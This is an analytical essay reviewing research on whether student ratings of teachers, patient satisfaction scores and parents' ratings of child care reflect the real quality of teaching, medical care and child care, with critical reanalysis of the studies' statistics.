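Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, used the records of 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. Students there cannot choose their lecturers. The registrar spreads women and recruited athletes evenly across the sections of each compulsory course and otherwise allocates students at random. Everyone in introductory calculus follows the same syllabus and sits the same exams at the same time. The lecturers divide the marking by question, so one marks question 1 for every student and another marks question 2. During the study years, calculus lecturers also could not set their own quizzes or assignments, so a lenient lecturer had no way to raise a failing student's grade.

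Whatever their major, the students then had to take further courses that build on calculus, including a second calculus course, physics and several kinds of engineering. Again they could not choose their lecturers. This let Carrell and West estimate each calculus teacher's value-added in the calculus course itself and follow-on value-added in the later courses. Because the later courses were compulsory, a weak calculus teacher could not improve the follow-on figure by driving weaker students out of mathematics, as might happen elsewhere.

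Teachers had a small effect on students' results in both calculus and the later courses. Having a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised results by about 0.05 standard deviations in each. The teachers who most improved calculus results were mostly not those who most improved later results. When Carrell and West ranked the teachers on both measures, the rankings correlated at −0.68.

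Carrell and West looked at six questions from the rating form, including ones on the clarity of the instruction, the teacher's knowledge and how much the student had learned. On all six, higher-rated teachers had higher same-course value-added in calculus but lower follow-on value-added. For the question about the instructor's effectiveness in helping the student learn, the rank correlation was 0.36 with same-course value-added and −0.31 with follow-on value-added. The teacher who came last in follow-on value-added came sixth in the ratings and seventh in same-course value-added, and so would have looked good to a promotion committee that saw only the ratings and the exam results.

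Teachers with more than three years' experience had same-course value-added 0.79 standard deviations lower than newer colleagues, and follow-on value-added 0.66 standard deviations higher. One possible reason is that all the lecturers see the exam in advance. Newer ones may keep closely to what it covers, while experienced ones may spend time on ideas that earn no marks on it but help students later.

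Carrell and West mention another explanation that is more favourable to the ratings. Students who did worse than expected in calculus may work harder in later courses to bring their average back up. In that case, the calculus teacher's follow-on value-added would include the results of effort that students made because the teaching was poor, and the low ratings would be deserved. Random assignment cannot rule this out, because it makes the groups comparable at the start of calculus but does not show why their results later differ.

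The paper describes students as punishing deep learning. The correlations do not quite show that. Suppose students respond only to how well a teacher prepares them for the calculus exam and are blind to everything else. Because the two kinds of value-added correlate at −0.68, ratings would then correlate with follow-on value-added at about

0.36 × (−0.68) ≈ −0.24

The observed correlation between ratings and follow-on value-added is −0.31, but it shrinks to about −0.10 when same-course value-added is held constant. Most of the apparent penalty for teaching that helps students later could therefore come from students not noticing, during the calculus course, what will help them in aeronautics two years later. Even so, a university that promotes people by their ratings would still tend to favour teachers whose students do worse in later courses.

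The two kinds of value-added may also be less negatively correlated than the −0.68 suggests. In the statistical model behind the rankings, their covariance is slightly negative, which implies a correlation of about −0.15, and the confidence interval includes zero and positive values. The −0.68 comes from estimates for individual teachers, which contain noise. If noise accounts for some of that figure, it probably accounts for some of the −0.31 too.

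### How much one section can reveal

The same model shows how much of a section's average calculus result is due to its teacher. The variance between teachers is 0.0028. The variance from things that affect a whole section for one term, such as a lively group of students, is 0.0255. Individual differences that the model cannot explain have a variance of about 0.70, and averaging over 20 students reduces this to 0.035. The teacher's share is

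0.0028 / (0.0028 + 0.0255 + 0.035) ≈ 0.044

This is the reliability of one section's average as a measure of its teacher. Its square root is 0.21, so even a rating that measured teachers perfectly would correlate at only about 0.21 with the results of single sections. In the follow-on courses, teachers differed more in their effect on their own students' results, and the same calculation gives a maximum correlation of about 0.54.

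So the defenders have a point, because multisection studies with one section per teacher cannot rule out a modest relationship in courses where teachers differ as little as they did in this one. The upper end of the confidence interval in the 2017 meta-analysis is 0.07. Where the ceiling on the observed correlation is 0.21, that would mean a true correlation of about 0.33.

The same calculation makes the early results harder to believe. If the ceiling is near 0.21, differences in teaching alone cannot explain an average of 0.43, let alone the 0.57 from the company studies. Something else must have raised the average, such as more able students in the popular sections, lively classes that raised both ratings and marks, or selective publication of results that were high by chance.

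### Milan and Texas

The Academy is unusual because its students are future officers and have no say in who teaches them. But a study at Bocconi University in Milan, which also assigned students to classes at random, found a similar result. Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2014), in *Evaluating Students' Evaluations of Professors*, measured teachers by their students' performance in later courses and found that the more effective teachers got lower ratings. They argued that students rate how pleasant a course was, including how hard they had to work, and cited as support that ratings also varied with the weather. In classes with many high-ability students, ratings matched the teachers' estimated effectiveness more closely. Perhaps able students find a demanding course less unpleasant, or understand its purpose sooner.

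Warnick and colleagues found a more favourable result at Texas Tech, a large public university. Using course ratings from 2006 to 2023, they compared about 3,200 teachers' average ratings with their value-added to students' grades in the following semester. Teachers whose ratings for teaching were one standard deviation higher had value-added 0.10 standard deviations higher. The figures were similar for ratings of the instructor in general (0.08) and of the course (0.09). The relationship is too strong to be chance, but ratings accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variation between teachers in estimated value-added.

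Student ratings showed no relationship with teachers' value-added to earnings, measured six years after students entered university. All three coefficients were within 0.02 of zero.

The positive result in Texas and the negative ones in Colorado and Milan may be compatible, because they concern different outcomes. Next-semester grades cover every course a student takes that term. Someone who has just finished calculus may be taking Spanish and history, where the calculus teacher mostly influences their confidence and study habits. Warnick and colleagues point out that teachers can also affect which courses students choose. A teacher who steers students towards easy courses will raise their grades. Academy students had to take the courses that depended on calculus, and those courses tested whether they had understood it.

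Teachers at the Academy also had an unusually clear choice between preparing students for a known exam and teaching beyond it. Lecturers who set their own exams can test for deeper understanding if they teach for it, and students who gain from this teaching may get better marks straight away. Ratings would then be less likely to diverge from later learning.

Differences in method may also contribute. Students at Texas Tech choose their teachers, and adjusting for the courses they took previously removes most of the resulting bias but perhaps not all. Random error in the value-added estimates could also hide a small relationship between ratings and earnings, since earnings depend on many things besides one lecturer. But random error could not turn a positive relationship between ratings and follow-on value-added into a negative one.

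Students rate a course while it is still running. They have some idea of how it is going and whether the lecturer is preparing them for the exam, but they cannot yet know how they will do in later courses or what they will earn. The findings more favourable to ratings concern results in the same course or the next term, as one would expect if students judge by what they can see.

### Do ratings follow grades?

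Students can see their marks, and at Texas Tech their ratings were more closely related to lenient grading than to value-added. A teacher rated one standard deviation higher was about 0.16 standard deviations more lenient and 0.10 standard deviations higher in value-added to grades. Warnick and colleagues measured leniency by how far a teacher's average grades exceeded those of others who taught the same subject at the same level. They did not adjust this measure for students' backgrounds, so a teacher with a strong class will look lenient. A teacher whose students earned higher grades by learning more will also look lenient. The comparison suggests that students favour easy graders, but part of the 0.16 may come from students rewarding good teaching.

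*Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning* (Gilbert and Gilbert, 2025) compared course ratings with results on an external exam, which lecturers do not mark. Students at Ross University School of Veterinary Medicine take this basic sciences exam, written by the US National Board of Medical Examiners, in their fifth semester. The study matched 160 courses, taken by 12 cohorts, to the relevant parts of the exam. Courses with higher ratings had higher median grades (a rank correlation of 0.35) and more students with As (0.38), but their students did slightly worse on the external exam (−0.18).

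Gilbert and Gilbert conclude that students judged courses favourably when they expected higher grades, without necessarily learning more. Ratings do seem to relate differently to grades than to external scores. But the study compares courses in different subjects, whereas the Academy study compares teachers of the same subject. If students found one science dry and another fascinating, and the dry one had an easier external test, ratings and scores would correlate negatively even if every teacher were equally good. A correlation of −0.18, which corresponds to about 3 per cent of shared variation, could easily come from such differences.

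Even a solid link between grades and ratings has several possible explanations. Good teaching might improve both. Students might give higher ratings to lecturers who mark generously or demand little work. Or students who are pleased with a grade, whatever the reason for it, may view everything connected with it more favourably.

In *Students' Grade Satisfaction Influences Evaluations of Teaching*, Kogan, Genetin, Chen and Kalish (2022) analysed about 19,000 individual evaluations from some 700 course sections at a large US public university. Students in the same section have the same lecturer, workload and marking standards, so these can't explain why those with higher grades give higher ratings than their classmates. The researchers also compared ratings by the same student in different courses, which rules out the explanation that good students are simply more generous raters. Higher grades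 went with higher ratings in both comparisons, and the researchers attributed this to students' satisfaction with their grades.

That is a reasonable reading, but classmates do not all learn equally from the same lecturer. If fast, abstract explanations suit one student and lose another, the first will get a better grade and can truthfully report better teaching. Comparing students within a section therefore controls for differences between lecturers, but not for differences in how well the same lecturer's teaching worked for each student.

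The team also tested a simple remedy. They randomly assigned some students to see reminders before filling in the form. The reminders either asked students to concentrate on teaching and learning or stressed how much the ratings mattered to the instructor's career. They did not weaken the link between grades and ratings. If students knew that their grades were swaying them and could set this aside when asked, the reminders should have had some effect. Either students do not notice the influence, or they think a good grade is evidence of good teaching.

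### When pupils describe their lessons

The best evidence in favour of ratings comes from schools. The Measures of Effective Teaching project, funded by the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation, studied about 3,000 volunteer teachers in US school districts. Pupils filled in a questionnaire called Tripod, developed by Ronald Ferguson of Harvard University, in which they reported what happened in their lessons, such as whether the class stayed busy and whether their classmates behaved as the teacher wanted. Their answers are closer to experience reports than to satisfaction ratings, although pupils also had to make some judgements, such as whether the class learned a lot almost every day.

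The project's first report, *Learning about Teaching* (2010), compared pupils' ratings of a teacher in one class with the test gains of another class taught by the same teacher, so that one cheerful and able group of pupils could not raise both the ratings and the gains. Teachers whom one class rated favourably tended to produce larger gains in the other. The answers that best predicted gains were about whether the teacher kept order and gave pupils demanding work, which pupils can report without having enjoyed the lesson.

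In a later phase, the project randomly assigned classes to teachers within schools. Pupils learned more with the teachers the project had predicted would be more effective, and the differences were about as large as predicted. The prediction combined the questionnaire with lesson observations and each teacher's earlier value-added, so the experiment strongly supports the combination but gives weaker support for pupils' answers alone. Earlier value-added predicted gains on state tests better than the questionnaire did, so a school that already has good value-added estimates gains less from the questionnaire than one with no test data.

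Several differences may explain why children's answers predicted learning when university students' answers about clarity and organisation, in the studies Feldman used, did not. The school project covered thousands of teachers, while a typical multisection study covers a dozen or so. School teachers also seem to differ more in their effects, which makes a relationship with ratings easier to detect. Carrell and West cite several school studies in which a teacher one standard deviation better than average raised test scores by about 0.10 standard deviations, twice the effect they found in calculus. Pupils also see far more of their teacher than most university students do, and it may be easier to judge whether a class is orderly than whether a lecturer has organised the material well.

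The school results are consistent with those from the Academy, where ratings also rose with results in the same course. The Gates project measured test gains in the year pupils had the teacher, and such gains often fade. Carrell and West cite one study in which about 20 per cent of teachers' effects on test scores remained after a year, and another in which about half remained after one year and, in mathematics, none after two. Pupils who can tell which teachers will raise this year's scores may not be able to tell which will help them two years later.

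## Do patients' ratings reflect the quality of their treatment?

Surgical patients see less of what they are rating than students who rate lectures. They are unconscious during the operation, and may never learn whether they received antibiotics at the right time or how many of the surgeon's other patients died. If people judge by what they can see, patients' ratings should track nursing, explanations and comfort more closely than technical treatment, and researchers have found roughly this pattern. But hospitals with more satisfied patients also tend to have slightly better medical results, for reasons that are less obvious.

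### Ratings and recommended treatment

The most direct check is to compare each patient's rating with the treatment that patient received. Chang and colleagues (2006) did this for vulnerable older people. *The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) reports that the study found no association between these patients' satisfaction and the technical quality of their care.

Jha and colleagues (2008) compared hospitals instead of individuals. They used HCAHPS, the standard survey that US patients receive after a hospital stay, and records of how often each hospital gave recommended treatments. Hospitals with higher ratings gave these treatments somewhat more consistently. *A systematic review of evidence on the links between patient experience* (Doyle, Lennox and Bell, 2013) reports that studies of this kind found a positive relationship for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia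 and the prevention of surgical complications.

The two results are compatible. A hospital with enough nurses and competent managers may give antibiotics on time and answer call bells promptly. Its ratings and treatment scores will then both be high, even if no patient notices the antibiotics. But a patient there whose doctor skipped a step may be as pleased as everyone else.

In surgery, Lyu and colleagues (2013) found little relationship between patients' ratings and the quality of care, even when comparing whole hospitals. They compared Medicare survey scores at 31 urban hospitals with the staff's record on measures such as antibiotic timing and blood clot prevention, according to KFF Health News' *Patient Satisfaction May Not Be A Good Indicator Of Surgical Quality*. With only 31 hospitals, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to stand out from chance, so the study could easily have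 missed a relationship as weak as the national one. Ratings were somewhat related to whether staff felt part of a team and free of excessive stress, but not to the staff's overall assessment of safety culture.

Patients sometimes notice when treatment goes wrong. Doyle and colleagues describe two studies in which patients' accounts of adverse events agreed with their medical records. In another study, medical reviewers classed only 2 per cent of patient-reported errors as real clinical errors, and most of the others as misunderstandings or as problems of behaviour or communication. Clinicians may be lenient when they judge other clinicians, but a figure that low suggests that patients mostly notice different failures from those medical reviewers look for.

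### Ratings and survival

Glickman and colleagues (2010) compared clinical data on 6,467 heart attack patients at 25 US hospitals with satisfaction surveys from 3,562 cardiac patients at the same hospitals. Hospitals with more satisfied patients did better on 13 of 14 measures of treatment. They also had fewer deaths than their patients' condition would predict, even after the researchers allowed for how well each hospital followed treatment guidelines. Patients at a hospital one quarter higher in the satisfaction ranking had 1.24 times the odds of surviving, and a similar rise in guideline adherence was associated with the same difference. If 5 in 100 patients died at the lower-ranked hospital, about 4 in 100 would die at the higher-ranked one.

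This is encouraging for ratings, but it comes from 25 hospitals, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for satisfaction (1.02 to 1.49) includes differences too small to matter. A hospital that reliably does one of the things measured probably does the others too, so the 13 favourable measures are not independent confirmations.

Sacks and colleagues (2015) studied 103,866 patients over 65 who had surgery at 180 hospitals. They compared the quarter of hospitals with the highest HCAHPS patient-survey scores with the quarter with the lowest. The risk of dying within 30 days was 11 per cent lower at the highly rated hospitals, and minor complications were also about 11 per cent less common. Major complications and readmissions were about equally common in both groups.

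Highly rated hospitals thus seem no better at preventing major complications, but deaths after a complication, which surgeons call failure to rescue, were about 13 per cent less common there. Staff can rescue a patient only if someone, usually a nurse, notices that the patient is getting worse. Glickman and colleagues found that satisfaction with nursing was the most important determinant of overall satisfaction. If the nurses who look in often and answer questions are also the ones who spot an infection early, patients are rewarding effective behaviour without knowing its medical value. Neither study measured how closely nurses watched their patients, so this remains a plausible guess.

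Patients can hardly be responding to the death rate. If 50 in 1,000 patients die at the low-rated hospitals, an 11 per cent reduction means 44 or 45 die at the high-rated ones. Patients could not detect that difference during their stay, and those who died did not fill in a survey.

### Do satisfied patients die sooner?

Fenton and colleagues followed individual people and found the opposite. In a national household survey, 51,946 adults who had seen a doctor in the previous year reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them. They also rated their care overall from 0 to 10. In the following year, the most satisfied quarter spent 8.8 per cent more on health care than the least satisfied quarter and 9.1 per cent more on prescription drugs. They were also more likely to be admitted to hospital, though slightly less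 likely to visit an emergency department.

The researchers had mortality data for only 36,428 of these people, whom they followed for an average of 3.9 years and at most six. In that time 1,396 died. After adjustment for age, income, insurance, health and earlier use of care, the death rate was 26 per cent higher among the most satisfied than among the least satisfied. Some later accounts misstate the period. For instance, Patient Safety Learning's *Hospital ratings often depend more on nice rooms than on health care* states that the most satisfied patients were 26 per cent more likely to be dead after six months.

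The table gives each group's death rate relative to that of the least satisfied quarter, with 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Satisfaction in the first year | All patients | Without the sickest patients |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 1 | 1 |
| Second quarter | 1.08 (0.88–1.31) | 1.17 (0.89–1.55) |
| Third quarter | 1.02 (0.83–1.26) | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |
| Highest quarter | 1.26 (1.05–1.53) | 1.44 (1.10–1.88) |

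Among all patients, only the most satisfied quarter died at a noticeably higher rate. The middle two quarters died at about the same rate as the least satisfied.

The obvious objection is that serious illness could explain both the higher satisfaction and the higher death rate. Someone with a serious disease sees doctors often, depends on them and may be grateful for their attention, and is also more likely to die. Advisory Board's *Higher patient satisfaction scores linked with poorer outcomes* reports that Ashish Jha, the Harvard health policy researcher who led the 2008 hospital study, suggested that the team might have wrongly lumped together the healthiest and the sickest patients. The paper gives some support for this, since people who called their health excellent and people who called it poor were both more likely to be in the most satisfied quarter than people in between.

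Fenton and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They repeated the analysis without people who rated their health as poor or had three or more chronic diseases, and the excess mortality grew to 44 per cent. (The paper says "and" instead of "or", but this step removed 16 per cent of the sample, while under 4 per cent rated their health as poor.) The ranges of the two estimates overlap so much that the increase may be due to chance. More importantly, the eight chronic diseases they counted did not include cancer, so a woman with cancer who described her health as fair could have stayed in the healthier group. The adjustments for earlier spending and hospital admissions would have accounted for some of her illness, but perhaps not all.

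Reverse causation is also possible. A patient who dies three years after giving a rating may already have been in declining health, which can bring longer appointments and more attentive doctors, and so a higher rating. Measuring satisfaction before the deaths does not rule this out.

Fenton and colleagues suggested overtreatment as one explanation. Doctors who try to please may agree to tests, drugs and operations that patients do not need, and some of these do harm. But a rough calculation suggests that hospital care is unlikely to explain all the extra deaths. About 10 in 1,000 people in the sample died each year, and the most satisfied quarter had about two more deaths per 1,000 than the least satisfied. It also had about 10 more people per 1,000 admitted to hospital in the year after the survey. If the extra admissions caused the extra deaths, about one in five of those additional patients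 would have died because they went into hospital. Unneeded drugs could add to the harm, and the true excess in deaths may be smaller than 26 per cent, but unmeasured illness seems a likelier explanation for most of it.

The study therefore gives little reason to think that pleasing patients increases their risk of death, and no reason to treat an individual's satisfaction as a sign of good medical care. Its results are consistent with those on heart attacks and surgery, because a hospital can have satisfied patients and good survival rates even if its most satisfied patients are among its sickest.

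### Nurses, noise and death rates

Young and Chen (2020) examined how much different parts of a hospital stay affect patients' ratings. They used Medicare data from 2007 to 2010 on more than 3,000 hospitals, about two-thirds of US general and acute-care hospitals according to *Hospitality, not medical care, drives patient satisfaction* (Dean, 2020). They measured technical quality by how well hospitals followed standards for heart attack, heart failure, pneumonia and surgery.

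*Hospitality Trumps Medical Quality in Hospital Patient Satisfaction Scores* (Cheney, 2020) reports that satisfaction was only 2.0 percentage points lower at the hospitals with the highest death rates than at those with the lowest. The gap between the best and worst tenths for technical quality was 3.3 points. For nurses' communication, satisfaction was about 50 per cent in the worst tenth and over 75 per cent in the best, a gap that Dean puts at nearly 27 points. The effect of noise at night was 86 per cent larger than that of the death rate and 40 per cent larger than that of technical quality, which would make it roughly 4 points.

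The contrast is probably real, but these figures exaggerate it. Patients rated the nurses and the hospital on the same form, so a patient in a good mood could raise both scores. Death rates come from separate records, and at a small hospital they depend heavily on chance, which weakens their correlation with ratings.

Young and Chen count nurses' communication as hospitality, along with quiet and clean rooms, and conclude that ratings push hospitals to become more like hotels. The comparison suits a garden or a waterfall in the atrium, but it is less fair to a nurse who comes quickly when a patient is in pain, because relieving pain is part of the treatment. A nurse who explains the tablets clearly may also prevent a mistake at home. Most of what affects the ratings in this study therefore falls somewhere between hotel service and medical care.

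The researchers also compared over 300 hospitals using 18 measures of local competition. On 17 of these, more competition was associated with less discontent among patients, and on 14 it was associated with lower medical quality. Young told Cheney that pressure to attract patients changes what hospitals spend money on. He gave the example of a $2 billion building with private rooms at Stanford. A vice-president there had told him it was largely a response to the damage that shared rooms were doing to Stanford's reputation.

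Hospitals have a reason to spend on amenities. *Hospitals As Hotels*, a study of Medicare patients with pneumonia in greater Los Angeles, estimated that raising a hospital's amenities by one standard deviation would increase demand for it by 38 per cent on average. Pneumonia mortality affected demand far less. Still, Young and Chen do not give enough support for the claim that competition lowers medical quality. Their 18 measures all describe the same local markets, so they are not independent tests, and cities with many hospitals differ from small towns in ways other than competition. Marginal Revolution's *Patients as Consumers in the Market for Medicine* (2020) accepts that patients respond more to nurses than to survival rates but considers the competition result weaker, because most economic studies find that competition modestly improves quality.

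### Patient ratings and safety grades

Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, found a larger gap when they compared hospitals' 2023 HCAHPS scores with their safety grades from the Leapfrog Group, a US non-profit. On a scale from 1 to 5, patients' average overall rating was 3.34 at hospitals with an A, 3.12 with a B, 2.77 with a C, 2.20 with a D and 1.57 with an F.

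Hospitals with an A for safety had average patient ratings nearly 1.8 points higher than those with an F, but only seven of the 1,390 hospitals had an F. About 93 per cent had an A, B or C, and the gap between A and C was 0.57 points. The paper does not report the standard deviation of hospitals' ratings, but if it is about one point, safety grades account for about 11 per cent of the variation in ratings between hospitals. Patients who choose by ratings would therefore get a safer hospital on average, but would often choose a less safe hospital over a safer one.

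Part of this relationship exists because Leapfrog bases its safety grade partly on patients' answers, using several HCAHPS results that include communication by nurses and doctors. Kang and colleagues do not mention this overlap, which matters most for their finding that hospitals with better nurse communication were more likely to have an A when other survey scores were equal. The overall hospital rating is not part of Leapfrog's formula, but patients who rate the nurses highly tend to rate the hospital highly too.

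In the same analysis, hospitals where doctors communicated better were less likely to have an A grade. Kang and colleagues sensibly warn against concluding that clear explanations harm patients. Scores for nurses and doctors are correlated, so a model that includes both can give one of them the wrong sign.

The paper's statistics also have problems. It is inconsistent about whether the model allowed for differences between states, which matters because average ratings vary by state (about 2.6 in Florida and 3.9 in Wisconsin, for example). It also reports a p-value of 0.003 for the differences in overall rating between grades, which is too high to be correct. Even if hospitals' scores varied as much as a five-point scale allows, chance would produce gaps this large among 1,390 hospitals in fewer than one in a million samples. The averages are still informative, but the tests need rechecking.

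### How consistent is the evidence?

Doyle and colleagues reviewed 55 studies in 2013 and concluded that better patient experience was consistently associated with safer and more effective care. They counted 429 positive associations and 127 cases of no association, and found a negative association in only one of 40 individual studies.

That tally gives a small association the same weight as a large one, and one study can contribute several associations. It also includes many results that have little to do with whether patients recognise good treatment. The review included an earlier meta-analysis in which 125 of 127 studies found that patients follow medical advice more closely when doctors communicate well. Judging by the size of the tally, Doyle and colleagues seem to have counted those studies one by one. Without them, the tally would be 304 to 125, still clearly positive. For objectively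 measured health outcomes, such as mortality and infections, the tally was 29 to 11.

A newer review, *Evidence on the links between patient experience and safety* (King, Ainley and colleagues, 2026), found less consistent results for safety. Of the 30 studies it examined, published between 2000 and 2023, seven found a consistent positive relationship, six found none and 17 had mixed results. All six that found no relationship had used overall satisfaction, but so had five of the seven with consistent positive results. The other two concerned information and communication. Overall satisfaction is evidently of some use as a measure, but it is unreliable.

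Worse patient experience did not go with better safety in any of the 30 studies. This is good evidence against the idea that hospitals generally please patients by treating them less safely. Every study concerned hospital or specialist care, so the evidence does not cover family doctors. None was a randomised trial, and King and colleagues rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. They work for Picker Institute Europe, which develops patient surveys, but their conclusions are more cautious than those of the earlier review. Twelve of the studies measured safety by asking people, mostly hospital staff, about safety culture. Happy staff may both describe their hospital as safe and be pleasant to patients, regardless of its infection rate.

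### Can warmth itself be treatment?

Some behaviour that patients reward may directly improve their health. Kaptchuk and colleagues (2008) tested this in *Components of placebo effect*, a trial of 262 adults with irritable bowel syndrome, which causes abdominal pain and disturbed digestion. One group stayed on a waiting list, another received sham acupuncture from a practitioner who said little, and a third received the same sham treatment from a practitioner who was warm, attentive and confident that it would help.

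After three weeks, 28 per cent of the waiting-list group reported adequate relief, compared with 44 per cent of those with a reserved practitioner and 62 per cent of those with a warm one. Science-Based Medicine puts the figure for the warm group at 61 per cent after six weeks, so the benefit lasted at least that long. The needles did nothing in either group, so the practitioner's behaviour explains the difference of 18 percentage points. Warm practitioners also spent longer talking to patients at the start, so some of the benefit may have come from the extra time.

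Patients reported their own relief. That is a suitable measure for irritable bowel syndrome, because treatment is meant to make people feel better. But patients who liked their practitioner may also have been reluctant to say that the treatment had failed, so symptom reports can suffer from the same bias as satisfaction ratings. The trial does not show that a practitioner's warmth would improve physical outcomes such as tumour size.

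*The Influence of the Patient-Clinician Relationship on Healthcare Outcomes* (Kelley, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2014) pooled 13 randomised trials from across medicine that tried to improve how clinicians dealt with patients, mostly by training the clinicians in communication. The outcomes included blood pressure, weight loss, pain and giving up smoking. The review excluded trials that gave one group more of the clinician's time and trials that measured only satisfaction.

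The average benefit was 0.11 standard deviations, so a typical patient in the improved groups did better than about 54 per cent of patients in the comparison groups. Kelley and colleagues note that aspirin's effect on heart attacks over five years is only 0.06 on the same scale. This comparison makes the relationship's effect look somewhat more impressive than it is, because a treatment that prevents a rare event scores low on this scale even if it prevents a large share of cases.

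Only five of the 13 trials changed the relationship between patient and clinician alone. In the other eight, patients or clinicians also received something extra, such as leaflets, coaching or monthly performance reports. In all 13, clinicians knew which group they were in. According to *Healing in a Social Context*, an older review by Di Blasi and colleagues found 25 trials, mostly of poor quality, none of which changed only the emotional side of care. In four trials that combined warmth with information, patients did better than with neutral treatment.

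Warmth therefore has some medical benefit, most clearly when the aim is to relieve symptoms. The friendly doctor in the clinic example earns the higher rating partly by helping patients medically and partly by being pleasant. But a kind doctor can still prescribe the wrong drug, and an average effect of 0.11 is too small to make ratings a good guide to treatment as a whole.

### Granted and refused requests

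Patients often ask a family doctor for a drug, a test or a referral to a specialist, and the answer that wins their approval may conflict with good treatment. Jerant and colleagues (2018), who included some of the researchers behind the mortality study, asked patients about 1,319 visits. I.M. Matters (2017) reports that 68 per cent of the visits included at least one request and that clinicians granted 1,441 of 1,691 requests, or 85 per cent.

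Patients whose clinician refused were less satisfied, even after the researchers allowed for their health, personality and worries. The Hospitalist lists the drops in satisfaction, which are in percentile points:

| Refused request | Drop in satisfaction |
|---|---|
| New medicine other than painkillers or antibiotics | 20.4 |
| Referral | 19.8 |
| Pain medication | 10.7 |
| Laboratory test | 9.2 |

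A 20-point drop would move a visit from the middle of the ranking to the 30th percentile. A doctor's average would fall by less, because most visits contain no refusal. Suppose one doctor refuses 15 per cent of requests and another refuses 30 per cent. With about 1.3 requests per visit, the stricter doctor makes 19 more refusals in 100 visits. If each refusal lowers satisfaction by 10 to 20 points, the stricter doctor's average will be 2 to 4 points lower. That could still put the stricter doctor many places lower in a league table if most doctors' averages are close together.

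The study found no clear drop in ratings when doctors refused requests for antibiotics, X-rays or other scans. Refusing them could still lower ratings, but the study may have missed the effect. It had only 250 refusals across seven types of request, so some types must have had very few.

Martinez and colleagues (2018) had far more data on antibiotics, from over 8,000 online consultations for coughs, colds and similar infections. About 91 per cent of patients who received an antibiotic gave the doctor five stars, compared with about 86 per cent of those who received another medicine and a little under three-quarters of those who received no prescription. Viruses cause most of these infections, so the antibiotics were probably useless for many of the patients who received them. But patients who received another medicine rated their doctors almost as highly. Patients may mainly want the doctor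 to take the problem seriously and do something about it, which doctors can often do without prescribing an antibiotic.

Neither study shows that patients rate doctors lower for good decisions in particular. 2 Minute Medicine's *Clinician denial of certain patient requests linked with decreased satisfaction* points out that Jerant and colleagues did not know whether the requests were for useful or low-value care. If a doctor wrongly refuses a referral and the patient gives a low rating, that rating reflects poor treatment. But a correct refusal may lower the rating just as much. Patients presumably thought they needed what they asked for, and most could not tell a justified refusal from a mistaken one.

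The way a doctor refuses probably matters. Medical Xpress' *Denying patient requests lowers physician ratings* (2017) reports Jerant's suggestion of watchful waiting, a middle way between refusing and agreeing at once. For example, a doctor might ask a patient with a cough to wait a few days and come back if it gets worse. Fenton and colleagues cite studies in which patients stayed satisfied without getting what they had asked for, because the doctor had dealt with the worry behind the request. Dealing with that worry takes longer than writing a prescription, so a doctor with ten minutes per patient has a reason to prescribe.

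Patients' ratings thus reflect how staff listened, explained and responded, how quiet and clean the ward was, and whether the doctor agreed to what the patient wanted. They can also reflect visible effort, since patients in Leonard's study in Tanzania were more satisfied when their doctors asked more questions and examined them more. They are a poor guide to whether the diagnosis was correct, the drug was the right one or a refused test was necessary. A hospital's average rating is somewhat informative about safety and survival, probably because good nursing and good management improve both ratings and outcomes. A single patient's rating is much less informative, and may be high simply because a kind doctor agreed to the patient's request.

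## Can parents, families and clients judge the care they rate?

Patients are at least present for their own treatment, while parents usually see a nursery for only a few minutes at drop-off and pick-up. A counsellor's clients attend every session but cannot know how they would have fared without counselling.

### Parents and observers in the same classrooms

In 1993, a team of economists and psychologists studied 400 child care centres in California, Colorado, Connecticut and North Carolina. Trained observers scored classrooms on the ECERS scale and its version for infants and toddlers, and parents rated the same features from 1 to 7. *Parents as Child-Care Consumers* (Cryer and Burchinal, 1997) compared the two sets of scores, using questionnaires from 3,134 parents. Parents' ratings were considerably higher, but the gap was smaller for features that parents could easily monitor. *Public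 and Private Purchasing Practices Drive Quality Down* (Neugebauer, 1995) reports that parents' ratings were closer to the observers' for how staff arranged the room and greeted children than for how teachers interacted with the children during the day.

Generous ratings can still track quality. A parent who gives 6 to a room that observers score at 4, and 7 to one they score at 5, has ranked the rooms correctly. Mocan (2006), in *Can consumers detect lemons?*, tested for this pattern in the same data. On 19 features common to both age groups, parents averaged 5.46 and observers 4.29, but parents' ratings rose with the observers' scores. For about 70 per cent of features, the data were consistent with parents adding a constant to the observers' score until they reached 7, the top of the scale. All rooms above that point get a 7, so parents' ratings separate poor rooms from decent ones better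 than decent rooms from excellent ones.

The averages for individual features contain a puzzle.

| Feature | Observers' average | Parents' average |
|---|---|---|
| Furniture and toys for play | 4.50 | 6.34 |
| Arriving and leaving | 4.35 | 6.02 |
| Meals and snacks | 3.77 | 5.11 |
| Block play | 4.09 | 4.11 |

Parents seldom see block play, yet their average rating of it almost exactly matches the observers'. Across all the features Mocan classed as hard to observe, the gap between parents' and observers' ratings was 1.06 points, compared with 1.29 for the easy-to-observe features. Cryer and Burchinal found the opposite pattern in the same data.

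The likely cause is how the analysis treated parents who answered "don't know". Mocan classed a feature as hard to observe if at least 10 per cent of parents gave that answer. Block play met this test, but its average covers 3,101 of about 3,130 parents, so it must include "don't know" answers coded as a number, probably zero. Without zeros, the standard deviation of 2.87 would require nearly every parent to have chosen either 1 or 7 on the 1-to-7 scale. If the zeros are there, parents who did give a rating gave much higher ones than the table shows, and the two analyses agree.

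### What parents go by

Parents who cannot watch the care may judge it by things they can see. Mocan examined three of these: an articulate director, a spotless entrance, and comforts for parents such as free coffee. At non-profit centres, parents overrated the care by an extra 0.31 points if the director was very articulate, and by an extra 0.52 points on the features that were hard to observe. Observers also scored those centres about 0.37 points higher, so an articulate director was a sign of quality there, but parents gave it too much credit. Some of the 0.52 may also arise because a director who explains the day well leaves fewer parents answering "don't know", which was scored as zero. That would raise the average even if no parent became more generous.

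The evidence linking very clean reception areas to worse child care is weak. Mocan (2002), in *The Market for Child Care*, reported that non-profit centres with very clean reception areas tended to provide worse care where parents could not see it. In the version he later published, that difference is about 0.14 points with a standard error of 0.15, so it could easily be due to chance. A clean entrance also had no clear effect on parents' errors.

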